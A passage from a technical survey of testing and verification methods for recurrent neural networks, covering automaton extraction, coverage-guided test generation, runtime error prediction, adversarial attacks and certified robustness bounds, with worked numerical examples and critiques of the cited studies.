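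If hidden states are mixed up in this way, a method that merges neighbours will combine states it should keep apart. But Fishell and colleagues grouped the hidden states using only their two main directions of variation. States that overlap in those two dimensions may be well separated in the full space, where a support vector machine could divide them. The comparison also covers only one controller.

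In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) combine extraction with proof. Their network has one matrix per symbol and the update $h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$. It reads a cell of a grid that serves as its external memory, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell, rather than classifying strings. They trained it to copy the steps of a hand-written program for addition, on numbers of up to three digits. Some of the resulting networks made no error in tests on numbers of 5,000 digits.

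To extract a finite automaton, Papazov and colleagues run the network on random inputs and merge hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other. If the result is contradictory, they halve the distance and try again. In one example, the extracted automaton stopped changing after 23 runs. They proved that such automata add correctly at every length, and did the same for multiplication and for an automaton that simulates other programs. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked the arguments themselves and used a program to check the individual transitions.

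Correct behaviour in training would not have established this. Papazov and colleagues constructed another machine, with 14 states instead of 11, that reproduces every step of binary addition for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Checking it against every possible training example of up to three digits would not reveal the error, but inspecting the list of its states and transitions would.

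The proofs are about the extracted machines. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no future run will leave the extracted graph, and they support this only with experiments. For a second type of network, whose hidden state is a list of probabilities, they state the condition in numbers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total difference between the hidden state and the ideal one, in which a single state has probability 1. Let $\rho$ be the largest rounding error in any score, and $\mu$ the smallest lead that the correct action has over its rivals in the ideal state. The network always chooses the correct action if

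$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

With a lead of 0.9 and negligible rounding, the hidden state could drift by a total of almost 0.9 without changing any action. It is hard to show that the drift stays below this limit on inputs of every length, because a finite number of runs cannot cover them all.

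## Testing guided by coverage of the network's internal states

An automaton too rough to reproduce a network's answers can still help show which of the network's internal states the tests have reached. Software engineers have long measured coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests have executed, because tests cannot reveal an error in a branch they never execute. This measure doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, because a single input runs nearly all of its code. The values that the network computes differ between inputs, so researchers measure which ranges of these values the tests have reached and generate new tests to reach the rest.

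The first such measure, neuron coverage (2017), counts a unit as covered once its value has exceeded a threshold. It suits networks with thousands of separate units, such as image classifiers. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied the measure to a language model with two LSTM layers that reads ten words at a time. Each layer counted as one unit at each step, so there were only 20 units, and at most four inputs were enough to cover them all.

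### A grid over the hidden states

*DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) introduced coverage measures designed for recurrent networks. The paper's program first runs the trained network on its training data and records the hidden state after every step. It then uses principal component analysis to find the $k$ directions in which these vectors vary most, and divides each direction into $m$ equal intervals, which gives $m^k$ cells. Each cell that contains a recorded hidden state becomes an abstract state.

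The program adds a transition from one cell to another if any recorded step leads between them in that direction. It also groups the inputs into cells and counts how often each kind of input led to each next cell. If one kind of input occurred 100 times in a cell and led to the same next cell 70 times, that transition has a probability of 0.7 for that input. The result is a Markov decision process, a model whose next state depends on the current state, the input and chance.

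Let $S_M$ be the set of abstract states that the training data reached, and $S_T$ the set that the tests reached. Basic state coverage is

$$\frac{|S_T \cap S_M|}{|S_M|},$$

and basic transition coverage is the same fraction for transitions. Two further measures also take into account which kinds of input the tests presented in each state, and one of these gives more weight to transitions that were common in training. A fifth, boundary coverage, covers cells that lie within a chosen number of grid steps of the training states but that the training data never reached.

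The one-number network from earlier, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, is small enough to work through. It should accept exactly the strings that end in 1, but with its threshold lowered to 0.4 it also accepts every string that ends in 110. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals: A up to 0.25, B up to 0.5, C up to 0.75, and D above that. Training on short strings of 0s and 1s reaches A, B and D, with these transitions:

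| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | D |
| B | A | D |
| D | B | D |

The test strings 0 and 1 visit states A and D and use two of the six transitions, so state coverage is 67% and transition coverage is 33%. Adding the string 100 raises state coverage to 100% and transition coverage to 67%, and adding 1011 raises transition coverage to 100%. The network classifies all four strings correctly, so the tests reach full coverage without finding the error.

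The grid is too coarse to expose the error. The hidden state is 0.36 after 10 and 0.41 after 110. Both values are in B, but the threshold lies between them. With intervals of 0.05 they would fall into different cells, and full state coverage would require a test that reaches the cell from 0.40 to 0.45. Even then, the string 1101 would meet the requirement without exposing the error, because it passes through that cell at its third step but ends in 1, and the network classifies it correctly.

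Interval C counts towards boundary coverage because it lies next to B and D, but no string ever puts the state there. Testers who don't know this could search for such a string forever. In a real network, they usually cannot tell which empty cells are unreachable.

### Judging the answer to a generated input

A program can generate thousands of new inputs, but testers also need a way to decide whether the network's answers are right. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In the example above, the specification determines the right answer. Speech recognition has no such specification, and paying people to transcribe every generated recording would remove much of the benefit of automatic generation.

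The usual substitute for a known correct output is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For instance, making a recording slightly louder should not change its transcript. A program can then test the network by comparing its two outputs, without needing the correct transcript.

Comparing a network's answers before and after a change to its input can raise false alarms when the change affects the meaning or makes the recording unintelligible. DeepCruiser therefore alters the volume, speed and clarity of each recording at most once, and Du and colleagues checked by hand that their 100 starting recordings were clear. The comparison can also miss errors. For example, it doesn't detect the mistake when a network wrongly accepts both 25.net and 26.net as email addresses, because the two answers match.

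For images and other numerical inputs, testers often set a maximum distance instead. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) counts a changed input as valid if its Euclidean distance from the original is below a chosen radius, and counts a valid input as an error if it changes the network's answer. The number of errors therefore depends on the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 4 allows a change of about 0.14 in every pixel of a 28 by 28 image, which looks like faint noise, or a switch from black to white in 16 pixels, which could redraw part of a digit.

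For language models, it's harder to tell when a changed output is an error. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the program replaced "monday" in the phrase "black monday" with a dollar sign, and the model's perplexity rose from 260 to 514. They treat such increases as a loss of performance, but a good language model should assign the new phrase a lower probability because it is stranger than the old one.

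### DeepCruiser on speech recognition

Du and colleagues tested DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, whose LSTM has a state of 2,048 numbers. They built the grid from a random fifth of the training data and kept three directions. Starting from 100 recordings, DeepCruiser repeatedly picked one, applied a random change such as white noise or a shift in pitch, and ran the network on the changed recording. If the transcript differed too much from the expected one, DeepCruiser saved the changed recording as a failed test. Otherwise, it kept the changed recording for further changes if the network had reached a new abstract state. The table gives the state coverage for four grids, each after 12 hours of testing.

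| Intervals per direction | Abstract states from training | Coverage of the 100 original recordings | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

Coverage rose by 17 to 24 percentage points on every grid, but more than half of the states that the training data had reached remained untested. At the start, the same 100 recordings covered 26% of the states on one grid and 5.5% on another, so a coverage target means little unless the grid is specified.

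Du and colleagues report that the average word error rate of the generated recordings was higher with finer grids, but they don't report how many tests failed. They also don't compare DeepCruiser with 12 hours of random changes made without coverage guidance, so the experiment can't show whether the guidance helped.

Their main evidence that coverage is related to errors comes from a separate experiment. They made 10,000 altered versions of 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. The versions with the most transcription errors tended to share the fewest abstract states with their originals. But a stronger distortion would change both the hidden states and the transcript, so the same pattern could appear even if searching for new states were no better at finding errors than adding more noise.

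All of these results concern basic state coverage, and Du and colleagues left the other four measures for later work. Of those, boundary coverage might be the most useful for the length failures described earlier, in which a long text takes the hidden state outside its training range. But the grid covers only three directions, and the hidden state could leave its range in others. DeepCruiser's changes also keep a recording's length roughly the same, so they are unlikely to produce states that build up only over long sequences.

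### Measuring gates and memory

testRNN measures parts of an LSTM directly, without a grid. Its cell coverage adds up the positive coordinates of the output vector $h_t$ and, separately, the negative ones. A step counts as covered if some test changes these two sums by more than a threshold in total. If the positive sum rises from 5 to 9 and the negative sum falls from −4 to −7, the total change is 7, which exceeds the threshold of 6 that Huang and colleagues used. Gate coverage counts a step as covered if the average value of the forget gate is high enough, which means that the network keeps most of its memory there.

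For sequence coverage, the program replaces the sum at each step with one of a few symbols and records which patterns of symbols occur over several steps. Two symbols give 64 possible patterns over six steps but about 268 million over 28, so the user selects a short range of steps. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a later version with two measures for gate values, one for changes in a single step and one for patterns over time.

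testRNN generates new images by moving along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the greatest effect on a chosen quantity. It picks the step size and the number of steps at random. For text, it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. Inserting or deleting a word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer, so these changes do not always preserve meaning. Huang and colleagues deliberately did not aim their mutations at uncovered items, so that a test set could not achieve high coverage merely by exploiting the definition.

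Their main example is an LSTM that reads a handwritten digit row by row, in 28 steps, and classifies 98.7% of test images correctly. They show the coverage reached by 2,000 generated images only as curves. According to Guo and colleagues, the fuller study of testRNN found 26 errors in 2,000 images with random mutation and 63 with targeted mutation.

RNN-Test makes coverage part of the search itself. Its hidden state coverage counts a coordinate as covered once it has been the largest in its vector. Each input can add at most one coordinate per layer and step, so with 20 inputs and a state of 2,000 coordinates, coverage cannot exceed 1%. Cell state coverage divides the range of the LSTM's memory values into five sections and measures the share of values in each. The program changes the input so as to increase

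$$\sum_{l}\left(h^{l}_{t-1} + c^{l}_{t} - h^{l}_{t}\right)$$

over the layers $l$, together with some values that are close to counting as covered. In an LSTM, a larger memory $c_t$ normally leads to a larger output $h_t$, so an input that raises one while lowering the other should cause unusual behaviour. For text, the program changes one word or character to the nearest valid one along the gradient.

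Guo and colleagues compared this with three other ways of changing inputs, using 25 sentences for the language model, 160 for a spelling corrector and 20 recordings for DeepSpeech. The success rate in the table is the share of changed inputs that made the network's output worse. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each kind of state coverage.

| Network and measure | Random changes | State coverage alone | Gradient attack | RNN-Test |
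|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, perplexity (150 for unchanged text) | 230 | 237 and 238 | 240 | 277 and 285 |
| Spelling corrector, success rate | 65% | 75% and 78% | 74% | 74% and 76% |
| DeepSpeech, success rate | 41% | 40% and 55% | 90% | 100% |

RNN-Test did best on two of the three networks, but coverage may not be the reason. On the language model, coverage alone did only slightly better than replacing a word at random. On DeepSpeech, it hardly changed the average error score, from 5.50 for the original recordings to 5.65 and 5.35 for the changed ones. Guo and colleagues do not report corresponding results for RNN-Test's search without the coverage term. When they added state coverage to the gradient attack, its success rate on DeepSpeech stayed at 90% and the language model's perplexity rose from 240 to 257.

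Guo and colleagues also used RNN-Test on an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits and found an error for 348 of 500 images, or 70%, against 3% for testRNN's targeted version. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because RNN-Test keeps one result per image and moves on once it finds an error, while testRNN counts all the images it generates. The two LSTMs also differ, and the one tested with RNN-Test was less accurate to begin with, at 96.9%.

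### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Coverage-guided testing assumes that test sets that reach more internal states also reveal more errors. A larger test set tends to do both, so a fair comparison needs test sets of the same size. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared subsets of five sizes, using seven coverage measures on six combinations of network and dataset, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of how many faults a test set finds.

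Other studies of image classifiers came to similar conclusions. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural images the network misclassified. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with measures of how well a network resists small changes to its input. Neuron coverage had correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 with one of these measures. Most of the coverage measures correlated with one another, so adding a second one may provide little new information.

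These results may not hold for recurrent networks, whose hidden states over time might provide a better measure. But Guo and colleagues found weak positive or even negative correlations between coverage and performance on their language model, spelling corrector and DeepSpeech, though they don't report the values. Coverage differed by less than five percentage points between methods whose success rates differed widely, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

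Guo and colleagues nevertheless defend coverage as a guide for the search. Li and colleagues had argued that it leads to much the same changes as an ordinary gradient attack, so Guo and colleagues plotted the changes that different methods made to the same input. The changes did not cluster together. This is evidence that coverage leads to different inputs, but it doesn't show that those inputs expose different faults. Many failing inputs can come from one pattern that the network has learned wrongly, as the families of errors in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' networks showed.

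*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) addresses this problem differently. It groups hidden states by k-means clustering, which places cluster centres where the states are dense, and uses each cluster as one state of a state machine. Most of its coverage measures consider only the states in which sequences end. Under such a measure, in the one-number example with the finer grid, 1101 would not count as a test of the cell from 0.40 to 0.45. Only a string that ends in that cell would count, and every such string exposes the error.

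Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for networks that recognise handwritten digits or spoken commands. For each coverage measure, they compared the network's accuracy on all inputs with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the relevant states. Transition coverage gave a statistically significant difference in all ten combinations of network and state machine, but basic state coverage did so in only five. They also describe their own basic measure for final states as consistently significant, but their tables show no significant difference in four of the ten cases.

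A significant difference can also mean that the network is more accurate in the covered states. This seems likely for a measure that counts inputs ending in a familiar state with a familiar label. A developer who generated more of these inputs would raise coverage but find fewer errors per test. To support coverage as a measure of test quality, Golshanrad and Faghih would have to show that, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage reveal more errors or a wider range of them, which their comparison doesn't test.

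*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of standard evaluations. It also describes how a team can use coverage without generating inputs, to choose which of its unlabelled inputs people should label first when labels are expensive.

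Coverage is most informative when it is low. In the small example, a transition coverage of 33% showed that no test had read a 0 after a 1. Full coverage neither showed that the network was correct nor bounded its failure rate.

### Predicting errors while the network runs

Golshanrad and Faghih also use their state machine to warn of errors while the network is in use, when nobody knows the correct answer. For each new input, their program follows the path through the clusters and computes six features. The two most important describe the cluster in which the input ends. Suppose 100 training images ended in a cluster, and the network classified 95 of them as a 7 and five as a 1. If a new image ends there and the network classifies it as a 1, the first feature is the share of those training images that were also classified as a 1, which is 5%, and the second is their number, which is five.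 Both low values are reasons to doubt the answer.

The other features count states and transitions that never occurred in training, and measure how probable the path is. To measure the path's probability, the program multiplies the probabilities of all its transitions. A single new transition makes this product zero, so the program also averages the probabilities. A decision tree then estimates the risk of an error by applying a series of simple rules to these features. Golshanrad and Faghih trained the tree on the network's mistakes on altered inputs, such as rotated digits and recordings with added noise.

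They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the grid from DeepStellar, Du and colleagues' successor to DeepCruiser.

| Task | Network | AUC with a grid | AUC with k-means clusters |
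|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Elman network | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Spoken commands | GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The clusters worked better in every case, with 15 to 100 states per network. The two features of the final cluster account for 91% of the tree's feature importance, so the path before it contributed little. The program can therefore give a reliable warning only after the network has read the whole sequence.

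Golshanrad and Faghih do not give a false alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from the AUC alone. If the risk scores of errors and correct answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an operator with an AUC of 0.92 could catch about 76% of errors while flagging 10% of correct answers. In 10,000 inputs with 200 errors, that means 152 errors caught and 980 false alarms, or more than six false alarms for each error caught. If errors were half as common, there would be about 13 false alarms for each error caught. That could be acceptable if a false alarm only makes a voice-controlled wheelchair ask its user to repeat a command, but it would create a lot of work if a person had to review each case.

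The reported AUC values may also be too optimistic for real use. Golshanrad and Faghih do not make clear whether they measured these values on inputs the tree had not been trained on. They also do not compare the tree with a simpler warning sign, the probability the network assigns to its answer. They acknowledge that the tree needs a representative collection of labelled errors, which is hard to obtain. A tree trained on rotated and noisy inputs may miss other kinds of error, especially where the network has confidently learned a wrong rule. For example, if the network accepts all strings without an @ and they finish in the same cluster as valid addresses, the features of that final cluster will indicate a safe answer.

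## Bounding the worst case around a known input

Coverage can guide the choice of tests, but each test still checks only one input. A proof of local robustness covers every input within a stated distance of a known one. For sequences, researchers usually set a separate limit on the change at each step. Let $x = (x_1,\dots,x_T)$ be a sequence with the correct label $y$. The network $N$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

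$$N(x'_1,\dots,x'_T) = y \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x'_t - x_t\rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t.$$

All the steps may change at once, so many tiny changes can push the hidden state in the same direction. The norm determines what counts as a small change within a step. Under the maximum norm, each number in $x_t$ may change by up to $\varepsilon$, while under the Euclidean norm, the length of the change vector may be at most $\varepsilon$.

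The one-number network from the first section, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, accepts the sequence 0, 1 because its final state, 0.76, exceeds 0.5. Lowering either input lowers the final state, so the worst allowed change lowers both by $\varepsilon$. The final state is then $\tanh(1-\varepsilon-0.5\tanh\varepsilon)$, which stays above 0.5 if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.303. In a larger network the worst change is much harder to find, because raising one input raises some coordinates of the state and lowers others.

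### Attacks from above, certificates from below

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network stays correct under every allowed change. Two easier measurements bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a harmful change to an input. Finding one proves that the input is not robust, but the attack can miss harmful changes, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a sound verifier proves robust, is a lower bound, because the verifier may return "unknown" for other robust inputs.

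Suppose a network classifies 96 of 100 test inputs correctly. An attack changes the answer on five of those 96, and a verifier proves that 87 others are robust. Worst-case accuracy on the 100 inputs is then between 87% and 91%. The status of the remaining four correctly classified inputs is unknown, though a stronger attack or a more precise verifier could settle it. An attack and a verifier can also bound the largest safe radius for a single input. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.05 and a verifier proves robustness up to 0.02, that radius is between 0.02 and 0.05.

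### How attacks use the gradient

Most attacks on a network whose parameters are known follow the gradient, as testRNN does when it generates images. To compute the gradient for a recurrent network, an attacker unfolds the recurrence, writing the $T$ steps as one long formula, and applies the chain rule. In the one-number example, the derivative of the final state with respect to the second input is $1-0.76^2 \approx 0.42$. The derivative with respect to the first input is half as large, because that input's effect passes through the factor 0.5. If the inputs are numbers, the simplest attack moves each one by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely.

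Words are harder to change gradually. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The LSTM represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers, and a slightly shifted vector usually belongs to no word. The attack therefore uses only the signs of the gradient, which show whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the current class's score. It selects a word in the review and replaces it with the word, from a dictionary of 10,000, whose vector differs from the original's in the direction that best matches those signs. It repeats the process until the class changes.

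The attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy on the 2,000 training reviews from 100% to zero, so worst-case accuracy on these reviews is zero if an attacker may replace any words. The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, out of about 71. This number is more informative than the success rate, because the program continues until the class changes. The attack also doesn't have to preserve a review's meaning. If it replaces "excellent" with "dreadful", the review may really have become negative, and the LSTM's new answer may be right. The LSTM was also a weak classifier even without the attack, with an accuracy of 78% on about 500 unseen reviews.

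Unfolding is expensive for long sequences. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) instead treats the hidden state as a system that the attacker steers, as in control engineering. The method computes each changed input from the original input at that step, in constant time, so the total work grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. (Hidden state poisoning works differently, because it inserts new tokens and so changes the length.)

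### Why intervals are not enough

The simplest verifiers store an interval for each coordinate of the hidden state, as the hand proof in the first section did. In the one-number example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the final state lies between about 0.69 and 0.82, so the network is robust at this radius. The intervals lose no precision here because the state has only one coordinate, and that coordinate increases when any input increases.

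With two coordinates, intervals can fail badly. Suppose each step rotates the state $(a, b)$ by 45 degrees:

$$a' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose both coordinates start between −1 and 1, so the possible states form a square. After one step, each coordinate can reach $\sqrt2$, so its interval becomes $\sqrt2$ times as wide. But they cannot both reach $\sqrt2$ at once, because $a'=\sqrt2$ requires $b=-1$ and $b'=\sqrt2$ requires $b=1$. Separate intervals cannot represent this constraint, so the next step starts from the whole larger square. After 20 steps, each interval is $(\sqrt2)^{20} = 1{,}024$ times as wide as at the start. The true set of states only rotates, and it coincides with the original square after every second step.

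The remedy is to keep each coordinate as a formula in the original inputs and compute its range only at the end. Twenty rotations by 45 degrees add up to two and a half full turns, so the formula is $a_{20} = -a_0$, and its range is −1 to 1. The range is exact as long as every step is linear.

### Carrying linear bounds backwards

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended this idea to networks with tanh, and to LSTMs and GRUs. Their method encloses each non-linear function between two linear ones and then works backwards from the output. For an Elman network with two steps, the score of class $j$ is

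$$F_j = w_j\cdot h_2 + b_j, \qquad h_2=\tanh(y_2), \qquad y_2=W^h h_1+W^x x_2+b.$$

To bound $F_j$ from above, the verifier first needs a range for each coordinate of $y_2$. On this range it draws one straight line above the tanh curve and another below it. Where the output weight in $w_j$ is positive, a larger tanh would raise the score, so the verifier replaces tanh with the upper line. Where the weight is negative, it uses the lower line. The bound is now linear in $y_2$, and inserting the definition of $y_2$ makes it linear in $h_1$ and $x_2$. The verifier then treats $h_1$ in the same way. At the end, only the inputs remain:

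$$F_j \le c + \Lambda_1 \cdot x'_1 + \Lambda_2 \cdot x'_2.$$

The largest value of the right-hand side over all the allowed changes is

$$c + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\big(\Lambda_t\cdot x_t + \varepsilon\lVert\Lambda_t\rVert_q\big),$$

where $q$ depends on the norm that limits the input. For the maximum norm, $\lVert\Lambda_t\rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With coefficients 0.3 and −0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, the worst change raises the bound by 0.05. Exchanging the roles of the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound on the score. The ranges for $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from similar calculations, starting with the first step.

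The network is robust if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all the others. Ko and colleagues use binary search to find the largest radius they can certify, raising $\varepsilon$ after a success and lowering it after a failure. They can also allow changes at only one step at a time, which shows where in a sequence the certified radius is smallest.

Bounding the scores separately can lose precision. Suppose $s$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the scores are $2s + 0.1$ for the correct class and $2s$ for the other. The lower bound on the first is −1.9 and the upper bound on the second is 2, so these bounds don't show that the correct class always scores higher. But the difference between the scores is always 0.1, so a verifier that bounds the difference directly succeeds. Prover, the verifier from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural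 Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), bounds the difference.

Ryou and colleagues also measured the advantage of linear bounds over intervals. Their speech classifiers use squares and logarithms to convert a recording into frequencies before passing it to an LSTM. When they used intervals for just these two functions, the share of recordings that Prover could certify fell from 86% to 61% for changes 90 decibels below the recording's peak, and from 70% to 20% for changes 80 decibels below it.

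### The loss at each non-linearity

The function $\max(0,v)$, called ReLU, shows clearly where linear bounds lose precision. It returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If the range $[l,u]$ of $v$ lies entirely on one side of zero, ReLU is linear there and the bounds are exact. If the range crosses zero, Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, enclose the function between two parallel lines:

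$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \max(0,v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

For $l=-0.04$ and $u=0.09$, the slope is $0.09/0.13 \approx 0.69$, and the upper line lies 0.028 above the lower one. At $v=0.09$, ReLU returns exactly 0.09, but the verifier has to allow for any value from 0.062 to 0.09. At $v=-0.04$, ReLU returns 0, but the verifier has to allow for values as low as −0.028.

A recurrent network carries this uncertainty into the next step, where the weights can enlarge it and more units add to it. After many steps, the bounds can be too wide to certify an input that is in fact robust.

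Splitting the range at zero removes the error for one unit. ReLU returns $v$ when $v$ is between 0 and 0.09, and returns 0 when $v$ is between −0.04 and 0. Every allowed input falls under at least one of these two cases, so the network is robust if the verifier can certify both.

Lin and Hong illustrate this with a network that runs for two steps, using assumed bounds and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. One unit at the first step ranges from −0.04 to 0.09, and another at the second step ranges from −0.02 to 0.05. They split the first-step unit because its error also passes through the recurrence before reaching the output.

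| Case | Lower bound on the correct class | Highest upper bound on another class | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | No |
| First unit's value between 0 and 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Yes |
| First unit's value between −0.04 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 | Yes |

The second unit needs no split. Real networks often need more than one split, but fully splitting $k$ units creates $2^k$ cases. Lin and Hong therefore rank units by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each hidden value contributes to the network's score. They consider the five top-ranked units whose ranges cross zero and allow at most 31 splits, exactly enough to split all five in every case.

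They tested the method on small photographs cut into sequences. For each of 50 images, they raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until ordinary linear bounds failed, and then tried splitting. With 32 ReLU units and eight steps, ordinary bounds failed on 47 images within the tested range, and splitting succeeded on 33 of them. Splitting succeeded on 17 of 50 images with 32 steps, and on only four of 50 with 128 units and 32 steps.

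These counts show how often splitting helps at the first radius where ordinary bounds fail, so a rescued image may have gained only 0.001 in certified radius. Lin and Hong also didn't compare SHAP with a simpler rule, such as splitting the earliest units or choosing at random, so the results can't show whether SHAP's ranking matters. Their verifier is still incomplete because it returns "unknown" when it reaches its limit on splits.

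### Products in an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies the outputs of two non-linear functions. Its output vector, for example, is $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the gate's input $o$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $c$ is the memory. This product depends on two variables, so its graph is a surface, and the verifier bounds it above and below with planes instead of lines.

Even the best planes leave a considerable gap. Suppose both $o$ and $c$ lie between −1 and 1. The product takes these values at the four corners:

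| | $c=-1$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $o=-1$ | −0.205 | 0.205 |
| $o=1$ | −0.557 | 0.557 |

On a plane, the average height of two opposite corners equals the height at the centre. The surface's heights at the two corners where $o$ and $c$ are equal average 0.176, so a plane above the whole surface must be at least that high at the centre. By the same reasoning, the other two corners mean that a plane below the surface can be no higher than −0.176 there. The verifier must therefore allow a range of at least 0.352 at the centre, where the product is exactly 0. If the ranges of $o$ and $c$ are half as wide, this minimum shrinks to 0.113, which explains why a small error in the ranges at one step can grow quickly at the next.

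The best planes have no simple formula, so Ko and colleagues search for them by gradient descent, separately for each product, which is slow. Prover samples 100 points in the rectangle of possible inputs and uses linear programming to find the plane that fits most closely under the surface at those points. The plane may still rise above the surface between them, so Prover calculates the largest overshoot exactly, by checking the corners and the points where the relevant derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. The lowered plane is a true lower bound regardless of which points were sampled, and more samples make it tighter.

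The plane that fits one product most closely may not be the best for the whole network, so Prover can compute four more planes, each from samples in one of the triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals. Every plane lies below the surface over the whole rectangle, and so does any weighted average of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in these averages for all the products together to make the final difference between the scores as large as possible.

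In Ryou and colleagues' small example, single planes show only that the correct output minus the other is at least −0.11, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. Weighted planes raise this bound to 0.01, enough for a certificate. But the printed coefficients can't be right, because at $o=1$ and $c=0$ the lower plane has a height of 0.05, which is above the product of 0 that it should bound from below. The example therefore explains the method but doesn't prove anything about its network.

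Cert-RNN, a verifier from 2021, uses zonotopes, which express every coordinate in terms of the same uncertain quantities and so preserve relationships between coordinates that intervals lose. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cert-RNN bounds the sigmoid and tanh with tangents, treats the products case by case, and gives better results than POPQORN.

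The volume between the upper and lower planes is the area of the rectangle times the gap between the planes at its centre. DeepPrism, Lin and colleagues' own verifier, minimises a weighted combination of this gap (weight 0.674) and a measure of how steeply the planes tilt (weight 0.326). The tilt measure adds up the differences in height between each plane's centre and its corners.

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to choosing the two planes together, but this gives the same result as choosing them one at a time, because the upper and lower planes appear in separate terms of the objective with separate constraints. The gap at the centre is also close to what Prover already minimises, since the average gap at many random points approaches the gap at the centre. The real novelty is the penalty on tilt, which makes the bounds less sensitive to the remaining uncertainty in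 $o$ and $c$, even if they fit the surface slightly less closely.

### How much the verifiers certify

The table gives results for LSTMs that read a handwritten digit in four or seven pieces. Every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, except in the first and last rows. Ryou and colleagues ran POPQORN and Prover at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Lin and colleagues ran DeepPrism and repeated the test of Prover with single planes.

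| Method | Units and layers | Steps | $\varepsilon$ | Share certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN, only the first step may change | 32, one layer | 7 | Largest found by search | Not applicable | 2,160 s |
| Prover, weighted planes | 32, one layer | 4 | 0.01 | 91% | 14.5 s |
| Prover, weighted planes | 32, three layers | 4 | 0.01 | 95% | 43.1 s |
| Prover, weighted planes | 128, one layer | 4 | 0.01 | 95% | 52.4 s |
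| Prover, weighted planes | 32, one layer | 7 | 0.01 | 63% | 32.1 s |
| Prover, single planes | 32, one layer | 4 | 0.012 | 45% | 1.5 s |
| DeepPrism, single planes | 32, one layer | 4 | 0.012 | 83% | 1.8 s |
| Prover, single planes | 32, one layer | 7 | 0.012 | 14% | 2.7 s |
| DeepPrism, single planes | 32, one layer | 7 | 0.012 | 53% | 3.0 s |
| Lin and Hong's splitting, Euclidean norm | 32, one layer | 7 | Raised until ordinary bounds fail | 8 of 50 rescued | Not comparable |

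The shares are out of 100 images that the network classified correctly. Multiplying a share by the network's ordinary accuracy gives its certified accuracy on all test images. For the first Prover network, this is 91% of 96.1%, or about 87%. The shares are also uncertain because the sample is only 100 images. A share of 63%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 72%.

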